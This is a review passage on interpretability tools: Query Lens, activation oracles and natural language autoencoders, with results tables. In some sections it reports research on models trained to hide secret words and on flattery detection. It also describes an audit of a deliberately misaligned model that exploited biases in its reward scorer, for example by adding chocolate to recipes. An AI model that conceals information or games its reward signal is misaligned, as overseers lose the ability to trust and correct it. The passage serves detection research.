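A logit lens applied to a feature shows only its direct effect on the output. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the effects that arise when later layers respond to the feature. With $J^k$ for the Jacobian of the update from attention or feed-forward block $k$, the score of every token is

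$$s = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J^k)\Big] d_i$$

where the product runs over all blocks after layer $\ell$. Keeping only the identity matrix $I$ in each factor gives the logit lens. The full product is the same kind of derivative that the J-lens averages over many prompts, but Query Lens evaluates it on a reference input.

A second version works backwards from the encoder direction $e_i$ to find the tokens that would activate the feature most if they replaced the current input token. Lee and colleagues checked how many of the tokens that activate a feature in real sentences were among this version's 25 highest-scoring tokens. For the output version, they artificially activated the feature in 100 neutral phrases, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The score is the percentage of these 25 tokens that were also in the lens's list.

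| Model | Inputs, logit lens | Inputs, Query Lens | Outputs, logit lens | Outputs, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens improves the input lists a lot and the output lists slightly, but it still misses most of the tokens that a feature promotes. Some of these misses may be due to synonyms, because a list with "physician" gets no credit if the feature promotes "doctor".

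The input and output lists also have little in common. The input version found at most 2% of the tokens that features promoted. For example, a feature might respond to "doctor" and promote "prescribed", so the name researchers give it depends on which list they read. Either list may not include the word a person would use for the concept.

### Features compared with probes

Rao and colleagues also compared two image classifiers, one trained on the strengths of their features and the other, a linear probe, trained directly on CLIP's vectors. With one version of CLIP, the feature-based classifier scored 72.9% on ImageNet and the probe scored 73.3%. On CIFAR-100, they scored 67.5% and 70.3%. Across two versions of CLIP and four image collections, the probe scored higher in six of eight comparisons, the feature-based classifier scored higher in one by 0.1 points, and one was a tie.

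The dictionary thus preserved most of what a probe can use, but didn't improve on it. Splitting or absorption could still have occurred, because the classifier can combine any number of features and so could recognise a person from separate features for men, women and skiers. Comparing the best single feature with a probe, separately for people and for elephants, would show whether splitting affects the category "person" more than "elephant".

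### Asking a model to describe a hidden state

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, doesn't need a dictionary. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* explains, researchers insert a hidden state into a language model's run on another prompt and ask the model to describe it. The description can be longer than one token, such as "a man in a coat" or "black hole", and researchers can accept any wording that means the same thing.

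The model may produce a familiar phrase instead of describing what the state contains. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports research on Patchscopes in which common word associations overrode the inserted information. For example, if a state represented a blue banana, the model might describe it as yellow because bananas usually are.

Training can make the model better at this task. *LatentQA* argues that probes with single-token outputs limit what researchers can learn from a state, and trains a model on hidden states paired with questions and answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more kinds of questions. Its activation oracle is a copy of the model being studied, trained on about a million examples. These are questions about instructions the model has received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words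 just before or after the position of the state.

The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After its second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

In a test on 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases. The best earlier method that used the models' internals, which was based on the logit lens, named it in 4%. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Secret words such as "moon" and "gold" have no common synonyms, so avoiding competition between synonyms probably contributed little to the gain on the secret-word test.

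### What an oracle's own habits add

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording changed their question-answering oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle also confidently invented a reason for a model's behaviour that had nothing to do with the text. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle about evaluation awareness with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, to offset its preference for the word mentioned last. They then compared the logits of those two words, so the result again depended on individual tokens.

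Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that part of the poor performance comes from how researchers score the answers. Oracles based on Qwen often output "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits gave an AUC of 0.83, so the logits contained information that was lost by applying a fixed threshold.

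Another criticism is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and then answer from that text, as any language model could. Bauer and colleagues therefore trained the oracle on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, giving it only states from the earlier part. This change, combined with using states from several layers and other changes, raised the oracle's average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, the oracle still didn't beat simple linear probes.

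They also suggest asking several times and keeping only answers that recur. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. This filter could again put concepts with many names at a disadvantage. If five samples are "doctor", three are "physician" and two are "medic", no answer reaches eight, although all ten may be right. Grouping synonyms before counting would prevent that.

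### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the average error

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructed state. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Nothing in this objective requires readable English. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The finished NLAs recover about 60 to 80% of the variance in the states.

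Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with logit lenses and sparse autoencoders, which can express a state only through a fixed set of tokens or features. In one of their tests, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only a little. Most of the information therefore doesn't depend on whether the verbalizer writes "man" or "guy". A researcher who searches the descriptions for "man" would still miss "guy", but a language model or human judge can accept both.

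Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test of NLAs in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even with other tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting them.

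The comparison isn't quite even. Both tools learned from general text that didn't mention the biases, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the biases. Its descriptions may therefore reflect that knowledge as well as the hidden states.

### Descriptions that are useful and false

When an NLA read a state from a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, its description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Such inventions are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge who saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86% of classification questions about the original texts. Yet the texts contradicted or failed to support 76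 to 93% of the descriptions' claims.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the hidden state, because a model can infer things the text doesn't mention. But many of the claims were plainly wrong, including several invented names for the same man. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details. For example, an NLA may correctly mention a Korean dynasty and then name a king who isn't in the text. For the goalkeeper, we should therefore trust "a sports player" more than the name of a club, especially if the name appears at only one position.

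Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state, not that the description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "tourist" whenever a state represented a skier, the reconstructor could learn to turn "tourist" back into the right state. Paraphrasing the description wouldn't expose the error, since the reconstructor might recover the same state from "holidaymaker".

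Changing a description and observing the model's behaviour gives independent evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description of a state from the couplet, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the original state. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit named no number. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but argue that the results don't show whether a state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards some answer.

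Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. With states and reconstructions scaled to length 1, the lowest possible average error for a description is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all states that the description fits. Suppose states point up, down, left or right equally often. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right average to zero, so it earns no more than an empty description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the state with the help of the description, so ruling out directions is useful. In three models, it kept much of the gain in useful information while unsupported claims grew less than in ordinary training. It can still reward false wording that helps with reconstruction.

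To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, add a short final phase of training in which a language model rewards claims that the text supports and penalises claims that the text contradicts. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. Vagueness is a predictable way to avoid errors, since "person" is true more often than "goalkeeper", but it makes a missing specific word even harder to interpret.

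They also found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. After the first 100 rounds, the NLAs kept getting better at reconstruction, but their descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which method a model was using to solve a maths problem.
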